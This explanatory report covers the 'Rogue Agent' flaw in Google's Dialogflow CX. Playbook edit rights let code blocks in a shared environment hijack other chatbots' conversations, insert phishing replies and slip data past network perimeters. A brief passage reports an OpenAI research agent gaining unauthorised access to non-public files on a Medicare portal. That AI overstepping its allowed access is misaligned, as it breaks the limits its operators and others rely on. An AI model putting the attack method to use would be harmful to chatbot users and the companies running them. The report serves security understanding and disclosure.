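# The "Rogue Agent" security flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, disclosed in July 2026

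## What did the researchers report, and what is Dialogflow CX?

Rogue Agent was a security flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build chatbots and voice assistants. On 7 July, the security firm Varonis reported in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of other chatbots in the same project, which is the container for a customer's Google Cloud resources. The intruder could then have read people's conversations with those chatbots and inserted false messages. Google finished fixing the flaw in June 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and Google told a reporter that it knew of no customer compromised through it, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*.

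### What companies build with the service

Google Cloud describes Dialogflow CX as a platform for adding a conversational interface to a mobile app, website, device or automated telephone line. Users can type or speak, and the service can answer in text or synthetic speech. Google also offers a simpler version for smaller chatbots, Dialogflow ES, but Varonis' report covers only CX.

Google calls each Dialogflow chatbot or voice assistant an "agent". A Dialogflow agent may only take pizza orders, although in 2026 people often use "AI agent" for a program that works through a long task on its own, browsing websites or writing software. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics* compares a Dialogflow agent to a human call-centre worker. The company prepares both for the conversations it expects, and neither needs a script for every possible sentence. Unlike the worker, one Dialogflow agent handles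 many conversations at once.

Varonis lists customer support, banking and health care among the common uses of Dialogflow CX. It notes that agents in these fields handle personal data and payment details and often connect to a company's internal systems. Other agents don't serve customers. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) used Dialogflow CX to build one that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries, so people can search a company's data without knowing the query language.

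Developers can build an agent with flows, playbooks or both. A flow, the older method, is a map of the conversation that the developer draws in advance. In Google's pizza example, separate flows handle taking the food order, collecting the customer's details and confirming the order. A flow consists of pages, and exactly one page is active at any moment. A page might ask for the customer's name and telephone number, keep asking until it has both, and then pass the conversation to the next page. The flaw was in a feature of playbooks, the newer method, which Google introduced after it brought its Gemini language models into the service in 2024.

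### How a playbook steers a language model

A playbook is a set of written instructions for a language model. According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, it has a name, a goal, a list of instructions, some sample conversations, and parameters that store facts such as what the user has chosen. Most of it is written in plain prose. In a tutorial, Google Cloud builds an agent for an imaginary shirt shop. Its ordering playbook is meant to help customers buy shirts in three sizes and three colours. The agent must ask for the size and colour if the customer hasn't mentioned them, then repeat the choice and ask the customer to confirm it. It must not quote prices, take payment or ask for a name and address. A second playbook covers the shop's address and opening hours, and a third greets customers under the name Samantha and passes them to whichever of the other two they need.

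The text takes effect through the prompt, the block of text that a language model receives and continues. Dialogflow CX assembles a new prompt at every turn. The prompt begins with Google's own instructions, which the customer can't see or edit. It then includes, in order, descriptions of the tools available to the agent, the playbook's goal and instructions word for word, as many of the sample conversations as fit, and the conversation so far. The model then writes the next reply or selects an action to carry out. The customer chooses one of Google's models from a menu; the documentation lists four versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

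A company can change how its chatbot behaves by rewriting a few lines of the playbook, without retraining a model. The new lines go into later prompts. Editing playbooks is therefore routine work, and a company might give edit access to whoever looks after the chatbot's wording.

### What a code block adds

Written instructions leave room for interpretation, so a developer who wants the same result every time can add a code block to the playbook, which is Python code that sits alongside the instructions.

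The sample in Google Cloud's *Code blocks* is a function that tests whether a number is prime, meaning a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The function rejects anything below 2. For other numbers, it tries each possible divisor from 2 up to the square root, since a number with no divisor in that range has none beyond it except itself. Given 91, it returns "false" when it reaches 7, because 7 times 13 is 91.

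The language model never receives this code. Its prompt contains only a description of the function and the types of its input and output. If a user asks whether 91 is prime, the model can call the function with that number, get "false" back, and use that result in its reply. A shop could use the same setup to place an order once a customer has chosen a shirt.

Code blocks can also run without being called by the model. A developer can set one to run when a conversation opens, or each time before the model selects its next action. This code can queue actions that run before the model's own choices, or fix the exact words of a reply. One of Google's samples makes the agent say good morning only before ten o'clock. These are ordinary features that help companies show a greeting or notice in the same form every time, but they also let whoever controls an agent's code override its model.

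According to Google's documentation, a code block is not supposed to store data or contact other computers directly, and a developer who needs to do either has to use a separate tool. In Varonis' tests, code blocks could store data and contact other computers directly.

### Projects, permissions and roles

Every agent belongs to a Google Cloud project, which the developer must create or choose before creating the agent. Deleting a project immediately deletes all its agents. A retailer might keep an ordering chatbot, a returns chatbot and an internal staff assistant in one project just because the same department pays for all three.

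A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation in a project, such as reading an agent's settings or changing its playbooks. Google bundles permissions into roles, and an administrator gives a role to a person, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program. According to Google Cloud's *Access control*, the person who creates a project becomes its owner by default, and an owner has full access to every agent in it. A "flow editor", by contrast, may have permission to change only one flow of one agent.

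An administrator can also limit a broader role to a single agent. In Google's example, a service account restricted this way can access the specified agent but not the others in the project. A company could use this to let an outside contractor maintain its returns chatbot without giving the contractor access to the one that takes payments.

Varonis' report centres on the permission dialogflow.playbooks.update, which allows someone to change playbooks. An administrator can grant it for a whole project or for one agent. Because playbooks include code blocks, the permission covers code as well as written instructions, and Varonis needed no other permission to add Python to an agent. Anyone allowed to reword the shirt shop's greeting could therefore also run a program on Google's computers. The flaw gave project owners no access to additional agents, since they can already edit every agent in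 the project. It mattered when someone had rights over only one agent, or had taken over the account of such a person.

### Where the code runs

Code blocks run in an execution environment on Cloud Run, Google's service for running packaged programs without having to manage a server. When customers use Cloud Run directly, they manage their own programs on it. Google managed the environment for code blocks, and according to Varonis, customers could not see into it or control it.

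All the agents in a project that used code blocks shared one such environment, so access to one agent could become access to others. Press accounts differ on how many agents were at risk. SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations* says every agent in the project was, and Varonis says the same in places. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) opens by limiting the danger to other agents with code blocks. This narrower version fits Varonis' technical description better, because an agent made only of flows and written instructions had no code in the shared environment to tamper with. Varonis did not report the flaw crossing from one customer's project into another's.

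### Which "AI platform", and which "rogue"

Varonis reported the flaw in Dialogflow CX. TechRadar's headline placed the rogue agent in "Google's AI platform" (Fadilpašić, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, 2026), but SC Media's summary of the same article, *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), names Dialogflow CX. TechRadar's phrase is at least as good a description of Google's general toolkit for building with AI models, which Google renamed from Vertex AI to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in spring 2026 (Campus Technology, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026). Varonis did not report a flaw in that toolkit or in CX Agent Studio, a newer chatbot builder that Google Cloud presents as "the evolution of Dialogflow CX".

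The weakness was in the conventional software around the Gemini models, not in the models themselves. Varonis did not need to trick a model with cleverly worded text, a technique known as prompt injection, and nothing in its account involves changing how a model works. An intruder who controlled the surrounding software could send a user a message that Gemini did not write, and the user would have taken it for the chatbot's reply.

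The name Rogue Agent comes from Varonis's comparison of the first chatbot to a turncoat spy who exposes colleagues, the other chatbots in its project, to the enemy. The comparison leaves out the human attacker. In the attack Varonis describes, a person with edit permission puts harmful code into an existing chatbot, and the service runs it like any other code, so no AI system acts against its operators of its own accord. In other news from 2026, "rogue agent" often did mean an AI system that acted in this way, or something close to it. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, used the phrase for an AI system that got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI's researchers had told the system to research public spending on medicines online, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian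 Medicare Portal*. It tried one technique after another to get the information and gained unauthorised access to non-public files.

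## Why could permission to edit one chatbot affect the others?

Permission to edit an agent's playbook included permission to edit its code blocks, and that code ran in an environment shared by the project's agents. Code from one agent could therefore alter software that the others depended on. Google let customers decide who could edit each agent, and nothing in Varonis' account suggests that anyone bypassed that control, but it did not stop a person with access to only one agent from running code that affected the others.

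### Editing a playbook included adding code

The software that manages an agent treats a playbook as one record with several fields. Google's *Dialogflow API . projects . locations . agents . playbooks*, a reference for programmers, lists the code block as one of these fields, alongside the playbook's goal and instructions.

Google Cloud's *Method* describes how to change such a record. The person or program making the change sends Google a playbook, and Google updates every field unless the request lists particular ones. The list lets a developer correct a greeting without changing other fields, but whoever sends the request chooses what is on it, so an administrator can't use it to keep someone away from the code.

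A single permission, dialogflow.playbooks.update, covered the whole record, and it predates code blocks. A Google Cloud reference page last updated on 15 January 2025 already listed it as required for saving a new version of a playbook. Code blocks arrived on 24 April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*. A company that let its copywriters edit playbooks in January had given them control over an agent's goal, instructions and sample conversations. By the end of April, the same permission probably also let them run Python on Google's computers, although nobody at the company had changed a setting. This is uncertain because Varonis did not report its findings until November and did not describe how the permission worked at launch. Google's one-sentence release note on code blocks is about getting "better control over playbooks" and does not mention permissions.

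The Hacker News concluded that a permission that seemed to allow editing content actually allowed executing code. Edited instructions take effect only through the prompts of one agent's language model. Someone could still do harm by rewriting the shirt shop's instructions so that its agent asks customers for their card numbers, but a neighbouring agent's model would never receive those instructions. Python code, however, runs without a model to interpret it, and can do whatever its author wrote to any file or connection that the environment leaves open.

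The feature was meant to run customers' code, and Varonis says the platform allowed this by design. Any service that lets customers run their own code is running programs written by people it doesn't know, so its safety depends on what those programs can access.

### Which roles included the permission

Google Cloud's access control guide summarizes the common roles without listing dialogflow.playbooks.update beside any of them. For most roles, the summary still shows whether the role includes that permission. Google defines "edit access" as permission to create, delete, edit and read any resource, and a playbook is one of an agent's resources, so edit access includes permission to edit playbooks.

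| Role | What it allows, in Google's summary | Could the holder edit playbooks? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Owner | Full access to everything in the project | Yes, for every agent |
| Project Editor | Edit access to everything in the project | Yes, for every agent |
| Dialogflow API Admin | Full access to all Dialogflow CX resources | Yes, for every agent |
| Conversational Agents console Agent Editor | Full access through one of Google's two consoles, edit access to "most agent data" through the other | Almost certainly |
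| Conversational Admin | Full access to one agent | Yes, for that agent |
| Flow editor, Intent Admin, Webhook Admin and similar | Changes to one kind of component | No, going by the summaries |
| Viewer, Reader and Client roles | Reading settings or holding conversations | No |

The flaw extended the access of users who were Conversational Admins for only one agent, or whose broader role an administrator had limited to one agent. Varonis does not say how many customers had set up their projects this way.

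Google offers ready-made roles that each cover one narrow area, such as flows, test cases, or webhooks (which connect an agent to a company's own servers). None of the roles in its guide covers only playbooks. To let a copywriter edit one agent's wording, a company could assign the Conversational Admin role, which includes the right to delete the agent. It could also build a custom role from individual permissions, as Google suggests for the tools that playbooks use.

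Giving people only the permissions their work requires, as security specialists generally advise, would not have helped here. Even the smallest custom role for editing a playbook would have had to include dialogflow.playbooks.update, which also gave the right to add code.

### How an administrator limits a role to one agent

The name of every playbook in Dialogflow CX lists its project, region, agent and own identifier, in that order. An administrator can use these names to limit a role to a particular agent by attaching a condition that each request must meet. In Google Cloud's example, the condition is that the requested resource's name begins with the permitted agent's name.

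Under this condition, someone with edit permission can change the permitted agent's playbooks because their names have the required beginning. Google refuses changes to playbooks that belong to another agent in the same project, because their names contain the same project and perhaps the same region, but a different agent.

The console where developers build agents has a sharing page. An administrator enters an email address there, picks a role for that agent and can set an expiry date. Google then adds the matching condition, so the administrator doesn't have to write it. Only someone with a separate administrative role for the project can open these settings, so an ordinary editor of one agent can't use them to gain access to another.

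The condition governs requests to the Dialogflow CX API, the interface that people and programs use to read or change an agent. Code already running in the execution environment can affect other things there without making such a request, so Google could apply the condition correctly every time and still not contain the code.

Google fixed another playbook flaw in the same period. According to Google Cloud's release notes, the function for importing playbooks lacked an authorization check, so a user with certain roles could have imported a specially prepared playbook to gain further privileges and potentially take over the project. Rogue Agent was different because the person adding the code had permission to add it. Google patched the import flaw on 15 March 2026 and announced it on 7 May, without linking it to Varonis or to code blocks.

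### One environment for all of a project's code

Varonis notes that Cloud Run isolates the programs it hosts from one another. But Google ran all of a project's code blocks in the same Cloud Run service, so this isolation separated the project from others without separating the agents within it. According to The Hacker News, the researchers found no real isolation between agents in that shared environment. This arrangement would explain why Varonis reported agents affecting others in the same project but reported no crossing into another customer's project.

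Google's documentation gave developers little reason to think that one agent's code could affect another agent. Google Cloud's *Code block system library* lists the objects and functions that Google supplies to a code block. They include the agent's own flows, playbooks and tools, the history of the conversation in the current playbook, and read-only facts about the session, such as what the user has chosen. Nothing on the list belongs to another agent. Neither this reference nor the main guide to code blocks mentions Cloud Run or the environment that agents in one project shared.

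According to Varonis, code blocks could reach more than Google provided to them because the environment's file system was writable and the blocks ran under a user account with enough privileges to change system files. Those files included the software that ran the code blocks of every agent in the project, so a change to that software affected all of them. If the files had been read-only, the agents could have shared the software without one agent's code being able to rewrite it.

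Whenever an agent used a code block, that software gave the code the conversation so far, the session details, and a function for setting the agent's reply. Code blocks need these for ordinary work, such as confirming a customer's order. But whoever controlled the shared software had the same access for every agent whose code it ran, so the flaw put users' conversations at risk as well as the running of the service.

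It also weakened any limit that Google had built into the library. For example, a code block was supposed to read session data without changing it. Such a rule depends on the library staying as Google supplied it, so it can't be relied on to restrain code that can alter the software around it.

Google let customers give a person access to one agent but not to others in the same project. Customers who did this needed each agent to be isolated, but the agents shared an environment that was isolated only at the project level. Varonis says that sharing an environment simplifies operations. The arrangement is easy to defend for a small company where the same three people build every chatbot, because separating the agents protects no one if everyone who can add code to one can already edit all the others.

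A change to the shared environment may not have reached every agent in a large company's project. Varonis writes that the agents "effectively" shared the environment, while The Hacker News describes a single instance of it. Cloud Run adds capacity automatically when traffic grows, and Varonis does not say whether a busy project could have several copies of the environment at once, or whether a change to one copy affected the rest. The researchers worked only in their own Google Cloud project.

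### What Google said code blocks could not do

Google Cloud's guide rules out storing persistent data or making direct remote calls to other computers in code blocks. Varonis did both in its tests and reported "no restrictions at all" on the Python code it could run.

That phrase is a little broader than the findings. It describes what Python could do inside the execution environment, but the same report also mentions limits. The researchers needed edit permission before they could add any code, and the Google credentials they found in the environment belonged to an account with few privileges.

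Google Cloud's *代码块*, a Chinese translation of the guide, contains the same two limits. Neither version is dated, so it is unclear from them whether Google wrote the limits before or after Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. The Chinese version is probably older, because its prime-number sample has mismatched brackets and could not have run, while the sample in the English guide works. The Chinese version also bars code blocks from reading or writing session parameters unless the conversation moves to a flow, whereas the English guide bars only writing and explains how to read them.

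Google may never have meant the limits on data and remote calls as security guarantees. The guide lists them as limitations, next to a rule about which names are valid in Python, and does not present any item on the list as protection against misuse. A developer could read them as practical advice not to expect a value to survive until the user's next message, and not to build an agent that depends on contacting a website from a code block. If that was the intention, "cannot" was a poor choice of word, because a customer deciding whether to allow code blocks near insurance claims would reasonably take it to mean that Google prevents these things.

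Only the limit on persistent data has much to do with one agent affecting another. If Google had enforced it strictly, nothing a code block did could have outlasted its own run, so one agent's code could not have left behind a change that affected the next agent. Blocking remote calls would have made it harder to send stolen information out of the environment, a separate weakness that Varonis also reported, but it would not have isolated the agents from each other.

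### An example with three chatbots

A retailer that also sells insurance might keep three chatbots in one project. One tells customers when the shops are open, another takes insurance claims, and the third answers staff questions about leave and pay. A contractor maintains the opening-hours chatbot. The administrator gives the contractor the Conversational Admin role for that chatbot only, until the contract ends.

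Under these settings, the contractor can add the Christmas hours, reword the greeting, or delete the opening-hours chatbot. If the contractor tries to view or change the claims chatbot's playbook, Google refuses the request. An administrator reviewing the project would see the contractor listed beside only one agent, which handles information the retailer prints on its shop doors. The retailer might reasonably vet this contractor less carefully than the people who work on claims, because the worst outcome might seem to be a customer arriving at a locked shop, or a misleading message from a chatbot that few people would trust with anything private.

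Suppose the opening-hours chatbot has a code block that works out whether a shop is open, and the claims chatbot has one that checks policy numbers. Before Google's fix, both blocks ran in the same environment and relied on the same software. The contractor's permission included the right to add code, and that code could alter the shared software. Someone misusing the contractor's access could therefore have read what customers told the claims chatbot and inserted messages into its replies. They could have done this without changing the claims playbook, which Google would still have blocked the contractor from editing.

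The staff chatbot might not have been exposed if its developers had built it entirely from flows, because it would have had no code in the shared environment to interfere with. But if they had later added a playbook with a small code block, so that the chatbot said good morning before ten o'clock, it would have become exposed too. This would have happened without anyone giving the contractor new permission, and the developers would have had no reason to think that a greeting could affect the privacy of questions about pay.

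The risk of the contractor's access depended on the most sensitive agent in the project that used code blocks, and which agent that was could change whenever another team added a feature. The administrator therefore could not have judged the risk by looking at the opening-hours chatbot alone.

Removing either cause would have kept the contractor away from the claims chatbot. If Google had kept the shared environment but offered a permission to edit only a playbook's wording and not its code, a contractor with that permission could have rewritten the opening-hours instructions, and the new text would have gone into that chatbot's prompts. Nothing in Varonis' account suggests that wording alone could alter the shared software. That ability would have stayed with the people the retailer had allowed to write code.

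Suppose instead that the contractor could still add code, but each chatbot had its own isolated environment. Malicious code could have damaged the software behind the opening-hours chatbot, which the contractor already controlled. It could not have reached the claims conversations through that software, because the claims chatbot would have run on separate software. The code could still have caused harm because, as The Hacker News points out, neither the open internet connection nor the exposed Google credentials depended on altering the shared software.

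## What could an intruder have done, and who was at risk?

An intruder who controlled the shared software could have read people's conversations with any chatbot whose code it ran, copied those conversations to an outside computer, and chosen the chatbot's replies. Varonis worked only in its own Google Cloud environment, so the harm it predicts for banks, clinics and shops is inferred. The attack required permission to edit a playbook. Most strangers wouldn't have had that permission, but a dishonest employee or contractor might have, as might someone who had stolen an employee's or contractor's account.

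### What users stood to lose

Code blocks received the whole conversation so far, so an intruder who gained access partway through would have seen the earlier messages too. Varonis describes access to conversations in progress and reports no access to stored records of finished ones. On that evidence, someone who had stopped using a chatbot before an intruder gained access was at little risk.

The exposure may also have depended on how often an agent ran code. Varonis writes that the altered software would run for every message from a user, while The Hacker News reports that it would run whenever a code block did. The two accounts differ only for agents that don't run code at every turn. If The Hacker News is right and a claims chatbot ran code only to check policy numbers, a user who left before giving one might have escaped exposure. Few other users would have escaped, because a single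 run revealed everything said up to that point.

The intruder didn't need to sit and watch, since the altered software could send each conversation to an outside server automatically.

It could also set the exact words of a reply. In Varonis' example, the chatbot asks the user to sign in again, and the intruder collects the password from the copied conversation. This is phishing, which means posing as a trusted organisation to get someone's private details. Phishing usually arrives by email or text message, and many people have learned to check the sender's address. That would not have helped here, because the user had opened the company's own website and started the conversation, and the false request would have appeared among the genuine replies. On a telephone line, the request would presumably have come in the usual synthetic voice.

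Matthew Radolec, a field chief technology officer at Varonis, told Axios that users could have been tricked into sharing passwords, insurance information or financial data, which attackers could use in later attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, describes similar reuse by groups that stole customer records in 2025 and then used the personal details to make fraudulent phone calls more convincing.

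### What Varonis tested and what it inferred

Varonis published a working demonstration of each main technical step. Its researchers replaced part of the shared software, made an agent give a reply they chose, contacted an outside server and obtained credentials belonging to a Google account. Google acknowledged that there was something to fix when it told Axios that it had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue.

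The evidence that one agent could affect another is a little less direct. The shared software makes this easy to believe, but Varonis does not describe a test in which someone with rights over one agent captured a conversation with another, or say how many agents its test project contained. In *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026), eWeek recommends attributing to Varonis both the explanation of how the flaw works and the claim that it reaches across agents, because it found no CVE or separate Google advisory that covered them.

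For companies that use the service, Varonis warns of large-scale deception of users, regulatory violations and damage to reputations, but it does not name a company, a law or a sum of money. The harm would presumably depend on what users tell the chatbot. An intruder who could read conversations with a clinic's chatbot would learn any symptoms that patients described. A pizza shop's chatbot would reveal names, telephone numbers and food preferences, which is still a breach of privacy but a much smaller one.

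Varonis reports no test in which it took records from the internal systems behind a chatbot, so theft from those systems is harder to assess. Its findings support the claim that an intruder could have read what a customer told a bank's chatbot, but they do not establish that the intruder could also have browsed the bank's accounts.

### A way around the network perimeter

Some companies use a product called VPC Service Controls to put a network perimeter around the Google Cloud services they choose. Google is then supposed to block requests that would carry data from those services outside the perimeter. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) recommends the product as a second line of defence. According to the report, even if an attacker runs code in a customer's application, the perimeter stops that code from making unauthorised requests to take data out.

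Code blocks could bypass the customer's perimeter because they ran outside it and had an open connection to the internet. When Varonis protected an agent with a perimeter and had one of the agent's code blocks contact an outside server, the request went through. The connection worked in both directions, so an intruder could also have sent new instructions in.

This undermined a precaution that a company may have taken specifically to prevent data theft. The customers with a perimeter were presumably those with more to protect, such as insurers and hospitals. Radolec told Axios that the case showed a failure to apply "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network.

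The flaw was narrower than Varonis' phrase "bypassed VPC-SC entirely" might suggest. Varonis found it in code blocks and does not report that outsiders could send requests straight to a protected database. An intruder could extract whatever the code could read, which by Varonis' account was mainly conversations and session details.

Still, the perimeter weakness affected some customers whom the flaw between agents did not, such as a company with only one chatbot.

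### Credentials that belonged to Google

The environment also gave code blocks access to credentials for a service account, which is an account used by programs. Varonis retrieved access tokens, which let a program act as that account. Google owned and managed the account, so the tokens did not give access to the customer's own resources.

The account's credentials gave little access to Google's own project either, because the account had few privileges. Varonis nevertheless calls their presence a serious architectural flaw and warns that attackers could have gained wider access inside that project, though this would have required Google to grant the account more privileges first. Varonis does not report that Google had done so or planned to.

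The Hacker News ranks this as the less serious of the two additional weaknesses and considers the direct risk limited. Like Varonis, it objects that an environment built to run customers' code should not give that code any such credentials. This seems right, because engineers sometimes give an existing account new rights for a new task, and a Google engineer doing so might not have known that customers' code could use the account too. But this was a possible future danger, and it adds little to what an intruder could have done to a chatbot's users in early 2026.

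### Who could have used the flaw

The Hacker News concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone using a compromised developer account. A member of the public could not have exploited the flaw by sending messages to the bot.

Stolen credentials are a common way into cloud systems. They were the starting point in 16% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025. Google Cloud's report gives 21% for the second half of that year, across the major cloud providers and other online business software. Both figures draw on Mandiant's casework, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

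| How the intruder first got in | Mandiant: cloud cases, 2025 | Google Cloud: cases across providers, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice phishing | 23% | 17% |
| Compromise of a third party | 17% | 21% |
| Stolen credentials | 16% | 21% |
| Email phishing | 15% | 12% |
| Insider | 14% | 7% |
| Exploiting a software flaw | 6% | 2% |

The row for stolen credentials understates how often intruders take over someone else's account, because phishing is often a way to do that. In voice phishing, a criminal may call a company's IT help desk, pretend to be an employee and persuade the staff to reset a password. Google Cloud classifies 83% of its cases as identity problems, a broader category that includes phishing, stolen credentials, insiders and compromised suppliers. The exact ranking may not last, because SecurityWeek attributes the high share of voice phishing largely to two criminal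 groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

Insiders are a smaller group, and Google Cloud notes that none of its insider cases took place on Google's own cloud. These insiders include people much like the contractor who looks after a retailer's opening-hours chatbot. Mandiant describes criminals who bribed contractors for passwords or other access to the companies they worked for, then stole data and attempted extortion. It also investigated North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities. Half of those cases went undetected for 122 days or more.

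Weak passwords look less alarming in a different count from Google Cloud's report, which covers only break-ins to customers' systems on Google Cloud. The share that began with weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% in the first half of 2025 to 27.2% in the second. Over the same period, the share that began with software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5%, mostly through other companies' programs that customers had installed and not updated. An intruder who gets into a customer's web server this way does not automatically gain permission to edit a chatbot.

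These percentages all come from break-ins that happened, so they don't give the chance that a particular company will suffer one. Neither report gives the number of stolen accounts that could edit a Dialogflow playbook. In a large company, perhaps a few dozen people out of thousands would have that right. The figures make the scenario in The Hacker News plausible, but a criminal would still have had to steal one of those accounts by chance or know whose account to look for.

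Even without the flaw, such an intruder could have made an agent ask for passwords by rewriting its instructions, if the stolen account could edit that agent. The flaw let the intruder do the same to other agents and send data past a perimeter, and it made the activity much harder to notice. At a company with one chatbot and no perimeter, the flaw gave the intruder little beyond concealment.

### How many agents were within reach

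Varonis and The Hacker News each say in some places that the flaw put every agent in the project at risk, and in others that it affected only agents with code blocks. The narrower claim fits the shared environment better, and Varonis uses it when it says that organisations using agents "with Playbook Code Blocks" were at risk before the fix. The broader claim appears in Varonis's summary of the danger and in the subheading of Fadilpašić's TechRadar article.

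Axios, which saw Varonis' report before publication, writes that an intruder could interfere with other chatbots "in some cases". It does not specify which, but it probably means cases where the other chatbots also used code blocks.

The difference could be large for a customer. If a company had twenty chatbots in one project and three of them used code blocks, then under the narrower account an intruder who could edit one of the three might have reached the other two. The remaining seventeen would have been safe from this flaw, though the company might have had to check each chatbot to identify them.

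### How severe it was

Varonis rates the flaw "critical", a word Axios and The Hacker News also use. No independent severity score is available. According to The Hacker News, the flaw received no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that often includes a severity score from 0 to 10.

Even a severity score might not have made clear how serious the flaw was. The usual scoring method would have lowered the rating because an attacker must already have an account with some privileges, and raised it because damage could spread beyond the part that the attacker first controlled.

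Varonis sells security products, and its report ends with a recommendation to use monitoring tools and an invitation to book a demonstration. That is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "catastrophic breach of trust", but not to doubt the tests. "Critical" fairly describes what could have happened at a company with a sensitive chatbot and a hostile editor, but it overstates the risk to the average Dialogflow customer, because many customers would not have had both.

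### How many customers were exposed

To show that the risk was real, Varonis writes, without giving a source, that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, actively use AI agents. The figure probably comes from Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), published five months earlier.

Microsoft's figure doesn't show how many companies Rogue Agent could have affected, because none of the agents it covers ran on Dialogflow CX. According to a footnote, Microsoft counted agents that businesses had built with two of its own products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, and that were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. A company would have been included if it had just one agent in regular service that dealt with at least one user, or completed at least one task by itself, in that time. The figure is reasonable evidence that large companies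 are trying out AI agents, though it may understate how many are, because it leaves out agents built with other firms' tools.

Neither Varonis nor Google has published the number of exposed customers, and the reports in Axios, The Hacker News, SecurityWeek and eWeek don't give one either. Axios calls Dialogflow CX widely used, but only customers that used code blocks were exposed. Someone who could edit one chatbot could threaten another only if both had code blocks, both were in the same project, and that person wasn't allowed to edit the second. Google may be able to use its own records to count the projects with at least two such chatbots. Finding which of those projects had people who could edit some of the chatbots but not others would mean examining each customer's permissions as they stood before the fix.

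## How was the flaw fixed, and could anyone have used it unnoticed?

Google fixed the flaw on its own servers in two stages, in April and June 2026, and has not published what either stage changed. Neither Google nor Varonis knows of an attack that used the flaw, but customers would have struggled to notice one because the attacker's most important changes would have happened inside Google's environment, where customers couldn't see them. Google's logs could record the playbook edit that came before those changes, but probably only for customers who had already turned on the right kind of logging.

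### The timeline

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | Google releases code blocks | |
| November 2025 | Varonis reports the flaw to Google | Six to seven months |
| April 2026 | Google issues a first fix | Four to six months |
| June 2026 | Google completes the fix | One to three months |
| 7 July 2026 | Varonis publishes its report | One to five weeks |

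Google took between six and eight months to fix the flaw completely after Varonis reported it. This is a range because Varonis gives only the month of its report and of each fix. The Hacker News puts the figure at about seven months. Axios mentions only the June patch.

No published account gives a start date for the flaw. It can't be older than code blocks, so customers were at risk for about fourteen months at most. The period may be shorter, because Varonis, which found the flaw in November 2025, does not say whether Google had set up the environment the same way at launch. It is also unclear how much danger remained between April and June, because that depends on what the first fix repaired.

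Varonis reported the flaw privately through a Google programme that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws, and published its findings only after Google had finished the fix. By then, the attack it demonstrated no longer worked against Dialogflow CX. Anyone who exploited the flaw earlier would have had to find it themselves or learn of it from someone who knew.

### What the two fixes changed

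Google's release notes for Dialogflow do not describe either fix. As of 6 September 2026, the newest entry was the one from 7 May about the playbook import flaw. Google Cloud sometimes uses these notes for security news. In December 2025, for example, it announced a fix for a flaw that let people bypass a login check in Dialogflow CX Messenger, the chat window companies put on their websites.

Google also publishes numbered security notices for its cloud products. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* and its feed version include 64 notices dated from 20 February to 28 October 2026, none of which is about Dialogflow.

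Varonis writes that Google has repaired "all affected components" and refers to the vulnerabilities in the plural, which suggests that the fixes also covered the open internet connection and the exposed Google credentials. Google told Axios that the problem was "fully mitigated", which is ambiguous. Engineers sometimes say "mitigated" when they have blocked the harm without removing its cause, but Google also uses the word in its bulletins for finished repairs.

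A customer can't tell from this whether the agents in its project still share an environment. Google may have separated them, or kept the shared environment and stopped code blocks from altering the software in it. Neither company has explained why there were two fixes. Google may have planned to repair different weaknesses at different times, or someone may have found that the April fix was incomplete.

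### Why the flaw has no CVE

A flaw's CVE number helps customers find out whether they need to update software they have installed. Rogue Agent was in software that only Google could change, so customers had no update to install.

Google Cloud said it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its products even when customers don't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It tags these CVEs "exclusively-hosted-service" and publishes an advisory on its bulletins page.

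The Hacker News reported in July that Rogue Agent had no CVE, and there is no sign that Google has assigned one since. A CVE published on 11 June 2026 covers the import flaw, but it is easy to mistake for Rogue Agent's because it concerns Dialogflow CX playbooks and appeared in the month when Google finished fixing Rogue Agent. Lutra Security's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026) credits Sreeram KL, not Varonis, with discovering the import flaw.

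Google has not published a rating for Rogue Agent and may have considered it less than critical. But it also assigns CVEs to less serious flaws on its own servers. In June it gave one to a flaw rated "high" in App Engine, a service for running web applications, that exposed some customers' request logs to others. At least three other Dialogflow CX flaws have CVEs, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD): the import flaw (NVD's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026)), an earlier one involving webhooks (NVD's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail*) and the Messenger flaw, which NVD lists as only "medium".

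A recent flaw in Application Integration, a Google service for connecting business software, looks quite similar to Rogue Agent. The service lets customers add their own scripts, and a user with standard permissions could have written one that ran arbitrary code on servers that Google describes as shared. Google fixed the flaw on 28 June 2026, rated it critical and gave it a CVE, while telling customers that they didn't need to act. On the published facts, it's hard to see why Google gave that flaw a CVE but not Rogue Agent. Google isn't entirely consistent about listing CVEs, though. In September it announced a critical flaw in a tool for managing computing clusters on other companies' clouds, and its bulletin listed no CVE.

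Google could still publish a notice about Rogue Agent. It announced the Application Integration flaw three months after fixing it, and announced another flaw almost nine months after fixing it in December 2025. As of 28 October 2026, the complete fix for Rogue Agent was only four or five months old.

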